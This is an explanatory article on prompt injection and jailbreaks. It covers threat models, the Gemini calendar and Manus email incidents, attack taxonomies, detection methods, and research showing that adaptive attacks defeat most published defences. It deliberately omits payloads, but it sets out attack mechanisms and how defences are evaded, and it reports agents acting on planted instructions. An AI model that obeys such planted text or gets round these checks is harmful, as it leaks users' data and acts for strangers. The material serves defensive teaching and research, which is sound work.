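# Defensive framing in AI security: explaining, recognising and reducing prompt injection without publishing working attacks

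## What prompt injection and jailbreaks are, and why examples of them are hard to share safely

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are attacks on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and both consist of ordinary text. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. Jailbreaking is prompting a model in a way that gets past its safeguards, so that it produces output its developer wants it to refuse. Both matter more now that companies connect models to tools. A model that can take actions, such as sending email or changing files, is called an agent, and an attack on an agent can lead to harmful actions as well as harmful text.

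Neither attack is rare. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers build injections, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, and a Google measurement of a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026. The people who run AI systems therefore have to learn what the attacks look like, and somebody has to teach them, test the systems and report what fails. All of this work requires examples. But because these attacks are made of text, an example can itself be a usable attack, and copying it from a lesson or research paper takes no skill.

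### Who attacks whom

A shop might run an assistant on its website. The shop's developer gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt. Customers type questions, and the assistant looks up their orders and reads product reviews.

A customer who types text that makes the shop's assistant disclose its system prompt, or recommend a competitor, has carried out a direct prompt injection. The target is the operator, here the shop. In an indirect prompt injection, the text is placed in material the model reads while working, such as an email, web page or calendar entry. For example, a stranger could plant text in a product review that makes the assistant, while reading the review for a customer, send that customer's address to the stranger. The main victim is the customer, who asked an innocent question. A jailbreak gets the model to break the usage rules its developer trained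 into it, for example by giving someone instructions for making a weapon. It need not involve the shop's own instructions.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) classifies the same cases by which check fails. In direct injection and jailbreaking, the person giving commands is an authenticated user who is entitled to address the system, but the request is not allowed. In direct injection, the user requests something that conflicts with the developer's higher-priority constraints, while in jailbreaking, the user requests something the agent may not do in any context. The planted review fails an earlier check because its author had no authority to give the assistant any orders.

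In practice, people use the two terms inconsistently. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, complained in a March 2024 post, "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. Under his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted and untrusted text together. But two standard references, OWASP's lists of the main software security risks and MITRE ATLAS's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection, as Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out. Damianakis and Psounis hold that the two overlap but neither contains the other. Using a role-play trick on a model that no developer has given any instructions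 is only a jailbreak, because there are no developer instructions to override. Leaking a shop's system prompt is only an injection, because it breaks only the shop's rules.

The terminology matters to buyers because a product sold as "prompt injection protection" may cover one of these attacks or all of them. A filter that catches requests for weapons won't catch a review containing a request for a customer's address.

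### One sequence of tokens

Prompt injection exploits a weakness in how an application feeds text to its model. The application starts with the developer's system prompt, then adds the user's message and whatever it fetches for the task, such as an email or product reviews. It joins these into one text, with short markers (role tags) labelling the source of each part. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete.

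Nothing in that loop separates the developer's tokens from the stranger's, and even the role tags are tokens. Developers train models to give a system prompt more weight than a web page, but according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the model resolves conflicts between instructions with learned heuristics rather than a hard constraint.

Damianakis and Psounis give the standard notation. The model's input is a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is outside data such as documents, web pages and tool output. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material. An attacker writes a text x and gets it into u (direct injection) or d (indirect injection), looking for the x most likely to produce a response that serves the attacker's purpose. Success is a matter of probability because the same input can produce different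 outputs on different runs.

Researchers can measure how little role tags achieve. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to read a model's internal activity and estimate which role the model assigns to each token. They trained them on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. In a test conversation about gardening, passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text, which showed that the style of the passages outweighed their labels. This was a case study on one small model, though similar tests on other models came out the same way. The measure also predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose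 from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

You can't tell from an instruction's wording whether it is hostile. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document with a line asking the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user wanted a summary, the agent should treat that line as content to report and not act on it, but if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the same line is a legitimate command.

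### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles an older problem called SQL injection. Applications use the language SQL to query databases, and a careless website builds its queries by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then make the database run it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command with a placeholder and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets that text as a command.

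In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) wished for a way to pass a model its instructions and data as separate parameters. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, "if not impossible", on the current architecture.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the point more forcefully in a post titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The post, by a technical director who signs as David C, argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. Databases are designed to handle instructions and data differently, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Defences such as marking the data, or training the model to prefer real instructions, therefore impose a distinction that the technology doesn't contain.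 The post instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a program with high privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who has none. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but the post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so its advice is mostly about limiting what the system can do once somebody has confused it.

He says only that prompt injection "may never" have a complete remedy, and this is a judgement about present models. Some researchers are trying to build the missing boundary between instructions and data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined this separation and gave a way to estimate how much of it a given model has. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the architecture itself, rotating the numerical representation of data tokens so that, from the first layer onward, the model has a signal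 of which tokens it may treat as instructions. Models built this way separate the two better, even without special safety training. But the separation is still a matter of degree, whereas a parameterised query keeps instructions and data fully apart.

A textbook can print an SQL injection attack because it can also print the fix. Prompt injection has no comparable fix yet, so readers of a published example would learn the attack but not how to end it.

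### The first report and the first leak

The question of what to publish about prompt injection arose when the attack was first discovered. On 3 May 2022 Preamble, an AI security company, wrote privately to OpenAI about a flaw in GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. This began a coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, allows a limited time for a fix and then publishes. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Preamble sent more examples the next day and ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May, but its timeline records no fix.

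The attack became public in September 2022 through several routes. On the 5th, researchers from Preamble and Tufts University posted *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2022), which mentioned the report to OpenAI and printed the sentence pattern they had used. Riley Goodside published his own examples on the 11th, and Willison named the attack a day later. On the 15th, a recruitment company launched a Twitter bot that ran on GPT-3, and the public began hijacking it. The next day, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that his amusement was turning to concern, because he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

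Preamble released its correspondence on 22 September. Jon Cefalu, who had found the flaw, explained why in a comment under Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022). He said the attack had been widely reported and people had already used it in the wild. By then secrecy protected very little, because a paper he co-authored had publicly shown the pattern seventeen days earlier.

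### From a description to a working exploit

Arguments about publishing "the attack" get confused when people mean different things by it. A class is a broad kind of attack, such as indirect prompt injection. A technique is a general method within a class, such as making untrusted text look as if it came from the developer. The payload is the exact text or file that carries out the attack. (Damianakis and Psounis use "payload" more narrowly, for the part of the text that states what the attacker wants.) A working exploit is a payload, with any instructions it needs, that succeeds against a real system without changes.

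A jailbreak also involves two versions of the same request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes the seed prompt, which states the harmful request plainly, from the attack prompt, which disguises it. An author can therefore discuss either the disguise or the harmful request without printing the other.

In most software, a description of a flaw is far from a working exploit. A bug report may state that a program mishandles memory when it opens a certain kind of file. To exploit that, an attacker has to find the faulty code, build a file that triggers the fault and get round the operating system's protections, which can take a skilled person weeks. With prompt injection, the description and the payload are both in plain English. Someone who reads that an attack works by impersonating the developer can write a first attempt in a minute. *Ignore Previous Prompt*, another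 early paper on GPT-3, found that even "low-aptitude" attackers could exploit the model with simple handwritten inputs. Blocking a payload after publication doesn't stop the attack either, because, as David C notes, there are endless ways to rephrase it.

Still, a first attempt at an attack usually fails. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, by the security firm NCC Group, tested six very similar wordings on one GPT-3 model with one task. Four worked, and the model harmlessly translated the other two. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the test's goal. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) reports a rate of 31% for undefended GPT-3 models in experiments from 2022. By Damianakis and Psounis's count, about 2% of the distinct submissions to two later public competitions achieved their objective.

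Newer models resist most crude attempts. Ye and colleagues found that standard injections against an agent succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model they tested but one, where the figure was 26%. They also cite work in which human red-teamers, people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, approached a 100% success rate against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Persistence accounts for most of the gap, and it takes little effort when each attempt is just one more sentence. The few payloads that work on a well-defended system are therefore far more valuable to an attacker than the general idea behind them, which is already public.

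The contrast with ordinary software is also fading as AI agents change how ordinary flaws are exploited. In November 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* warned about attackers who use AI agents to break into systems. According to the Brazilian newspaper O Liberal's report on the warning, *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, none of the flaws involved was new, but the attackers could exploit them faster, more persistently and more cheaply. If agents take over the engineering needed to turn a bug report into an attack, bug reports in any field will begin to resemble prompt injection examples.

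The amount of detail defenders need may differ from one defender to the next. A developer deciding whether an assistant should be able to send mail needs to know that indirect injection exists and what an attacker could do with that permission, but doesn't need to see any payloads. Someone training a detector may need thousands. How much attackers gain from published detail depends on what is already public. Damianakis and Psounis, for example, have released a free collection of 444,498 attack instructions, all taken from existing public datasets.

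## How to describe an attack through its threat model

Designers who can do without payloads still need to know more than that prompt injection exists, and they can get the rest from a threat model. A threat model is a description of what a system has to protect, who might attack it, what they control and what they could achieve. Security engineers wrote threat models for ordinary software long before there were attacks on chatbots. They suit prompt injection well because most of what a designer needs to know is about the system around the hostile text rather than the text itself.

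### The fields of a description

Eight fields are enough to describe most prompt injections. One example is the shop from the previous section, where a stranger plants text in a product review and the assistant sends them a customer's address.

The *asset* is what the attacker wants, here the address. It determines how much the flaw matters. If the assistant couldn't look up addresses, the same review would only be a nuisance. The *attacker* field records who could do this and what access they start with. Anyone can post a review, so the shop can't rely on vetting people. The *text the attacker controls*, which the developer must treat as untrusted, is the body of the review, but not the system prompt or the customer's question.

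The *route* is how that text reaches the model. The assistant fetches reviews whenever a customer asks about a product, so the developer should also check whatever else it fetches then, such as sellers' descriptions. The *permission abused* is something the assistant is allowed to do and the stranger is not, here reading order records and sending messages. In the NCSC's "confused deputy" description, this is the deputy's privilege. The *consequence* is what happens, and to whom. It needs its own field because an attacker can harm one asset in several ways, for example by reading an address or by changing it.

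The *conditions required* are everything else that has to be true for the attack to work. The customer has to be logged in, ask about that product and use an assistant that sends messages without approval. Authors can easily forget this field, but without it nobody can reproduce the attack or judge how likely it is. The last field is the *control that breaks the chain*. The attack needs every link, so the shop can stop it by removing any one, for example by letting the assistant write only to the customer's own address.

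A jailbreak has a simpler threat model, because the attacker is the user, the text is the user's own message and the route is the chat box. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* states its threat model well. Its adversary can submit one prompt and read the response, has no access to the model's weights, training data or system prompt, and gets no further turns in which to adapt. The paper also lists what the benchmark excludes, including attacks that need privileged access, tamper with training or exploit the surrounding infrastructure. The exclusions matter as much as the rest, because without them a buyer could read a good score as evidence about an agent that handles email.

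### The Gemini calendar flaw

In January 2026, the cybersecurity firm Miggo Security disclosed a flaw in Gemini, Google's AI assistant, that exposed people's private meetings through Google Calendar. Miggo had reported the flaw to Google, which confirmed and fixed it. The description below draws on two news articles, SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* and one in The Hacker News.

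| Field | The Gemini calendar flaw |
|---|---|
| Asset | Details of the victim's meetings, including private ones |
| Attacker | Anyone able to send the victim a calendar invite |
| Text the attacker controls | The description of the event in the invite |
| Route | Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of events on the user's calendar |
| Permission abused | Reading the user's private events and creating new ones |
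| Consequence | A new event held a summary of the private meetings, where the attacker could read it, while the user saw a harmless answer |
| Conditions required | The user asks Gemini about their schedule, and calendar settings let the attacker see the new event |
| Control that breaks the chain | Google's fix, which neither outlet describes |

The planted text had no effect until the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, although Miggo described the attack as working without direct user interaction. The Hacker News also quotes Miggo's qualification that the attacker could see the new event in "many enterprise calendar configurations". SecurityWeek omits this, so an administrator who read only that account wouldn't know to check the sharing settings.

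Several design changes follow from the table, and none of them requires a look at Miggo's payload. To close the route, Google could have Gemini answer questions about the schedule from titles and times alone, ignoring descriptions written by strangers. The cost is that Gemini could no longer report the agenda in a new client's invite. (A title is also text that a stranger can write, so this narrows the route without closing it.)

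The attack can be blocked more cleanly by restricting the permission. Answering a question about Tuesday's meetings requires only reading the calendar, so the application could withhold the event-creation tool while Gemini answers, or it could ask the user to approve each new event. Approval helps only if the user can see the event's full contents and who will be able to read them, because someone who sees just "Create event?" has little reason to refuse.

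Google could also make every event that Gemini creates private by default, but that would block only one route for leaking data. The security firm Praetorian, quoted by The Hacker News about a different flaw, warns that data could leak through any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to.

According to SecurityWeek, Miggo found that the payload's text was plausible as a user's own request and did harm only when Gemini carried it out with the tool's permissions. A filter for suspicious phrases would have had little to find, so it looks like a weak defence. A defender can learn this from the description without having the payload.

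Earlier research on Gemini gives another reason to describe the route before the wording. *Invitation Is All You Need!* describes an injection placed in the subject of a Google Calendar invite and demonstrates 15 ways of exploiting Gemini's assistants. Miggo's later injection was in the event's description. A filter built around the earlier payloads could easily have missed Miggo's, whereas a rule covering all text in a stranger's invite would have applied to both. The later flaw existed even though the route was already known, so even a good description protects people only if someone acts on it.

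### Six levels of detail

The table describes Gemini and Google Calendar in detail but gives little about the injected text beyond its class, indirect prompt injection. Authors can describe that text at six levels of detail, and each level helps defenders and attackers to different degrees.

The least detailed description gives only the consequence, that strangers can obtain customers' addresses through the shop's assistant. The shop's owner can then prioritise the problem, switch the feature off or warn customers, while an attacker learns that the shop is worth trying. Adding the class of attack lets the owner send the problem to the right team and rule out the wrong remedies, such as a filter on what customers type. An attacker learns to plant text for the assistant to read instead of typing it into the chat, but this is already general knowledge.

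The mechanism, which the previous section called a technique, is how the text gets the model to comply, for instance by imitating the developer or hiding a request in an encoding. Knowing the mechanism lets a defender check whether an existing defence applies to the attack at all. If the request is encoded, a filter that checks only the raw characters is useless until the application decodes them. The same knowledge gives an attacker enough for a first attempt, which will probably fail.

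A structural description adds the parts of the attack text and their order, but not the wording. A security team can use it to write test cases or to build a detector that matches the arrangement rather than particular words. An attacker can use it as an outline, which is easy to fill in for prompt injection. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) describe mechanisms structurally but avoid publishing verbatim templates, or transformation settings that would materially help an attacker.

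A reusable template is finished wording with a blank for the goal. A tester can fill the blank hundreds of times to compare systems on the same attack, but an attacker can also fill it repeatedly without understanding why the wording works. A template that works for many different harmful requests is a universal jailbreak. This is probably the attacker's largest gain at any level, because it removes the need for skill and most of the need for patience.

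The exact payload lets people replay one attack. The developer can confirm that the attack used to succeed and now fails, and operators can search their logs for copies of the payload. An attacker gets a working exploit against any system that still has the flaw.

Most design decisions, then, need only the consequence, the class and the mechanism, while the template and the payload help an attacker most. This ordering is inferred from how the attacks work, not measured. An important exception is that detail about the system can also help an attacker. If Google had left the calendar flaw open, the table above would have shown an attacker where to plant text, which permissions to target and when the text would take effect. Only the wording would have been missing, and Miggo's wording was innocuous. Leaving out the payload therefore does much less good while a flaw is open than after it is fixed.

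### Naming attacks without quoting them

People can discuss mechanisms without samples only if they agree on what the names mean, and often they don't. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) collected the attacks mentioned in 932 research papers and found 29 different names for one attack, GCG, which searches automatically for strings of tokens that defeat a model's safeguards. When names are this inconsistent, the surest way to tell a colleague which attack you mean is to paste it. A shared taxonomy removes that reason for passing samples around.

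MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, published a taxonomy of single-message jailbreaks in February 2026. It did so because organisations that drew on informal collections of attacks were in effect running different tests. The paper by Maple and colleagues sets out four families, which divide into eight categories and then seventeen mechanisms.

| Family | How the prompt gets past safeguards | Categories |
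|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | It changes the surface of a harmful request but keeps the meaning | Plain perturbations; transfer perturbations |
| Encoding abuse | It hides the request in another representation or format | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt carriers | It openly tells the model to drop its rules, or assigns it a role without them | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
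| Composition and ordering | It arranges the parts of the message so that the harmful one gets through | Context framing; fragment assembly |

The next level down is the mechanism. Plain perturbations, for example, divide into character-level edits, such as swapped letters or odd spacing, and reworded phrases. This distinction shows readers what a defence has to handle. Character edits break up the words that a simple filter matches, so cleaning up the spelling before filtering should help, but it would not help against euphemisms.

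To arrive at these groups, the team drafted a tree, tried to place attacks from the literature in it, and split, merged or redefined branches until each attack belonged in exactly one place. A prompt that combines several tricks goes under the dominant one, or is left out if none dominates. The aim is for people working independently to give the same prompt the same label.

The taxonomy also separates the hazard from the attack. A hazard is the kind of harm that could result, such as a privacy violation or violent crime. An attack is the means of getting the model to produce it. One attack can lead to several hazards, and several attacks can lead to the same hazard, so a useful report names both. Suppose a model gives out weapons instructions twice, once in response to an encoded request and once in response to a role-play. The hazard is the same, but the two failures need different fixes,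 because decoding the input does nothing about the role-play. A report can label the second failure "role-play attack, weapons hazard" without including a prompt that someone could reuse.

Maple and colleagues want a prompt's label to depend only on what an observer can see in the prompt, but they distinguish plain perturbations from transfer perturbations by how the attacker produced them. An attacker writes a plain perturbation by hand for one prompt, and finds a transfer perturbation through automated rewriting or repeated probing, in order to reuse it. A defender who finds a reworded request in a log can't tell how its author came up with it. Damianakis and Psounis had this problem when they mapped the MLCommons categories onto their own. They had to split some of the MLCommons categories by production method, and they left out automated prompt search because it is a way of finding attacks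 rather than a kind of attack text.

Iyer and colleagues keep the two apart, with a separate category for methods of generating attacks. Their scheme is also much broader, with 507 entries in a grid. The four rows are the attacker's goals: getting past safety training, hijacking the system or its tools, extracting information, and disrupting the service. They come from STRIDE, a standard threat-modelling checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team left out spoofing and repudiation because they judged that neither applies to attacks on a running model. The six columns are the layers of defence that an attack gets round, such as input filtering or the boundary between trusted and untrusted sources.

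A position in this grid is close to a small threat model because it combines the attacker's goal with the defence that failed. Safety bypass and hijacking are often confused, so an explicit rule separates them. An attack belongs under safety bypass if it succeeds through harmful output, and under hijacking if it needs the model to act. The grid also covers indirect injection. Maple and colleagues exclude this from the MLCommons taxonomy because it involves several components and uncertainty about where text came from, so the Gemini flaw falls outside that taxonomy.

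It doesn't fit neatly into the grid either. Gemini had to act, by creating an event, which points to hijacking, but the attacker's aim was to extract information. The rule about output and action doesn't decide between those two rows. Of the 49 entries for indirect injection, 45 are under hijacking, 4 under service disruption and none under information extraction. Yet the same paper says that two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test indirect injection for information extraction. The team included an entry for injection through calendar invites, although no paper in their collection mentioned it. They derived such entries from other security literature or from threat-model reasoning. Listing a plausible attack before anyone writes a paper about it is one of the better uses of a taxonomy, and it doesn't require a sample.

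Labels from the grid are fairly reliable. Iyer and colleagues used a language model to classify most of the attacks, and people who checked 200 of those classifications judged 92% correct. When two people labelled the same attacks, they chose the same cell 86% of the time. That is good enough for surveying a field. For example, the team found that three leading benchmarks together covered at most 6 of the grid's 24 cells, and readers can follow that finding without seeing any prompts. But a report about one incident should include the threat-model fields along with the label, because a careful colleague might dispute the label one time in seven.

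Most security teams will first meet two older vocabularies, OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS. Maple and colleagues put OWASP among the frameworks that sort threats by risk, such as data leakage. They consider these frameworks useful for risk registers, audits and conversations with non-specialists, but too coarse for building tests, because very different attacks share a label. OWASP also classes jailbreaking as prompt injection, so readers can't tell from the label alone whether the attacker was the user or someone else who planted a document. ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, which is closer to what an engineer needs. An author who uses either vocabulary should add a sentence on who controlled which text. The label is then useful because it connects a new finding to a list that the reader's organisation may already use.

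### Tasks that need real samples

Some defensive work requires real examples of attacks, most clearly the training of detectors. A classifier learns from examples, so the developers and security companies that build detectors need many samples of hostile text, along with harmless text that resembles it. Defining the types of attack may also require samples. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, sorts them into seven families and refines that scheme using attacks collected in a red-teaming challenge. Its appendix includes concrete examples of each technique.

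Testers need the exact payload to confirm a fix, because the description only tells them which step of the attack to block. In the calendar case, Google's engineers were responsible for this testing, and Miggo was the natural choice for a second check. Testers also need variants of the payload, since a change may stop the original only by blocking its wording. They can write these variants themselves once they know the attack's structure.

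Benchmark builders and auditors need samples as well. Maple and colleagues require runnable prompts for every category in their taxonomy and give "indirect reasoning abuse" as an example of a label too abstract to test. Their labelling guide also includes at least one standard example of each mechanism, so that people classifying a new attack can compare it with the example. Insiders' access to these samples is partly why outsiders can use the taxonomy to discuss attacks without seeing any.

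An operator investigating an attack on its own system also needs the attack's text, to find out how far the text spread and which other users' assistants read it. The operator usually has a copy already, because the attacker delivered it.

Most of these people can get what they need privately. Miggo could send its payload to Google, and a benchmark's owner can show prompts to an auditor. This is harder for a small company or independent researcher who wants to build a detector but has no red team, no incidents to learn from and no standing with the large developers. They depend on samples that others have published.

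## Recognising an injection attempt in a running system

Published samples are mostly used to train classifiers that read incoming text, but that is only one of four places where an operator can notice an injection. In the shop from the first section, the assistant fetches the planted review, the application joins it to the customer's question, the model proposes to send a message, and the application sends it. Each step provides different evidence, so an attack that looks harmless at one step may be obvious at another.

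### The incoming text

The earliest check scans a document before the model processes it. The simplest method searches for phrases known from past attacks. A more flexible method uses a classifier, a small language model that developers train on harmless text and known attacks, to score each new document. Both methods rely on wording, which is weak evidence when planted text can look like a user's own request, as it did in the Gemini calendar attack.

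Filtering on known injection phrases also causes false alarms. When Google's threat-intelligence teams searched an archive of the public web for popular injection phrases, most matches were harmless, and many of those were in research papers, educational posts and security articles. A lesson that prints payloads can therefore set off its readers' own filters, which is a small practical reason to describe attacks rather than print them.

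Another check looks for text that a machine will read but a person won't see, such as comments in a page's source code or white letters on a white background. This is a good clue on the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found about 70% of injections in parts of a page that browsers never display, and site owners had used styling to conceal many of the rest. But ordinary pages also contain undisplayed text, such as descriptions written for search engines, and the check misses attacks in visible text. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported one such attack.

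The check also has to read a version of the page that still shows what was hidden. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models read pages in four formats. Smaller models reading plain text obeyed the hidden instructions most often, up to 8% of the time. When the format kept the page's structure, the models obeyed 0.2–1.1% of the time. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was a comment or a hidden element, so a classifier that reads only the converted text can't use them.

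### The origin of the text

The application can record which database or sender each passage came from, information that the text itself doesn't show. It can keep this record outside the prompt, where no stranger can edit it. The record doesn't show that a passage is hostile, but it makes later checks more precise. For example, a model's proposal to send an email is more suspicious if a stranger's text entered the context just before it.

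Records of where text came from become unreliable when one system copies text from another. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* covers research by the firm Tenet in which a company's own security tools deliver the attack. A firewall blocks a malicious request and logs it, and an AI agent later reads the log entry, which comes from a trusted product but contains text the attacker wrote.

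An assistant's memory can also hide where text came from. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes emails that get a personal assistant to save a false note about its user. The assistant loads the note at the start of later sessions, when it looks like the assistant's own work. A label recording the text's source is therefore useful only if it stays with the text in every copy, summary and log.

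Developers can also put the labels in the prompt, but this works only if the model follows them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method, Spotlighting, which marks off trusted text with special delimiters. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while attacks tuned against the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

### The plan compared with the request

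If a customer asks whether a coat runs small and the assistant, after reading a review, proposes to email someone, that action is suspicious even if the review looked innocent, because the question gave no reason to send an email. A fixed rule or a second model can compare the customer's request with the proposed action. The second model should not see the review, because an attacker could have included instructions for that model too.

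A defence called MELON detects injection by running the agent twice and comparing the tool calls. The first run is normal. In the second, MELON replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarise whatever the tools returned. If the agent tries to make one of the same tool calls in both runs, the instruction for that call probably came from the data, since the second run doesn't include the user's request.

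Nasr and colleagues found that MELON helped against some human attackers. On one task, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, although people still found 69 successful attacks across the models tested. Automated attacks did much better, succeeding on a Llama model in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know about the defence and in 95% when the attacker had its full details.

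Comparing the assistant's plan with the user's request works best when the request is narrow. If the request is "Deal with my inbox", almost any email the assistant plans to send will look reasonable. The comparison also can't catch an attack that needs no tool, such as a review that gets the assistant to praise a bad product.

### The action itself

Just before the application carries out a tool call, it can check the exact recipient, destination and data. It can flag a recipient the customer has never written to, a web address outside a known list, or a tool that this kind of task never needs. *7 Types of Malicious AI Traffic to Watch Out For* (Doerrfeld, 2026) lists unexpected follow-on tool calls among the signs of planted instructions. The security vendor Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) gives a sensible reason for watching behaviour instead of wording: the payload is natural language, and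 the data leaves through tools the agent is allowed to use.

A harmful action can still look normal. Miggo's attack created an event in the user's own calendar, which is an ordinary use of a calendar tool. The vendor Security Arsenal points out that an agent acts with the user's full session privileges. Software that monitors accounts may therefore record the agent's action as the user's, so agents need their own identities in the logs.

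### When the warning comes too late

Researchers at Salt Labs tested how Manus, an AI agent, handles mail from a connected Gmail account. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Manus detected their first malicious email and alerted the owner, but the researchers noticed that it had started to follow the email's instructions before a security mechanism stopped it. They then sent a disguised, harmless test payload. Manus acted on the content while still working out what it was, and warned the owner only afterwards. The problem was later fixed.

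Manus detected the attack, but ran its check too late. A check can prevent only the steps that wait for its result, so the application should hold incoming content until the check finishes, and check each tool call again before carrying it out. Opening, converting or decoding a message should also wait if it can cause code to run. Developers can easily mistake these steps for reading and put the check after them.

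Waiting for checks slows the agent down, so an operator may prefer to let it do reversible things, such as saving a draft, and check them afterwards. Sending an email isn't reversible. A late warning still lets the operator respond to the incident by cutting off the agent's access and telling the people affected, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

### The base-rate problem

Because most documents are harmless, even a very accurate detector is hard to use. Suppose a company's assistant reads 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

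It catches 99 attacks and misses one. It also flags 1% of 999,900 harmless documents, which is 9,999. That makes 10,098 alerts, of which 99 are real, or just under 1%. In general, if *p* is the share of documents that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless documents it flags, the share of alerts that are real is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

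When the share of messages that are attacks, *p*, is tiny, the false-alarm rate *f* matters far more than the catch rate *d*. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would add one real alert. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false alerts, and about half of the remaining alerts would be real.

The rate on the open web may be lower than 100 in a million. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion addresses, about 8 per million, and many of those were not malicious. At that rate, the same detector would raise more than 1,200 false alarms for each correct one. Their keyword search did far better, since nearly half of the pages it matched held a real injection. It wrongly matched only about nine pages in a million, but it could find only attacks that used one of its 3,963 phrases.

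With automatic blocking, the company in the example loses 101 harmless documents for every attack it stops. Blocking makes sense if letting an attack through would do more than 101 times as much damage as losing a harmless document. The shop can drop a flagged review with little harm because the assistant has plenty of others to read. But if a detector blocks one in a hundred of a company's customer invoices, the company will soon switch it off.

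Human review doesn't scale either. At two minutes per alert, 10,098 alerts take about 337 hours, or nearly three and a half hours for each attack found. A reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms is also likely to dismiss the next alert, even if it is real.

Running a second check on the flagged documents can reduce false alerts. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 98 real alerts and 100 false ones would remain. The mistakes will probably overlap, though, because a security article that quotes an attack may trigger a false alert in both. For its web scan, Google first searched for phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results.

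Operators can also check only the cases where attacks are more common. As an invented example, suppose that only 2,000 of the million documents lead the agent to propose writing to an unfamiliar recipient, and that 50 of those are malicious. Checking only those 2,000 with the same accuracy would raise about 69 alerts, few enough for a person to read carefully, and 72% of them would be real. The check would miss the other 50 attacks if they didn't involve such a proposal.

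### Attackers who adapt

The 99% detection rate in the example assumes that attackers keep sending the kind of text the detector was tested on. An attacker who fails can reword the message and try again. Even if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a hundred attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" because an attacker needs only one that works.

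Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to them. Most of the defences had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each one with the methods that seemed most likely to beat it. One of the automated methods was a search in which a language model proposed an attack, the researchers ran it against the defended system, and the model revised it based on the result, up to 800 times. They also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

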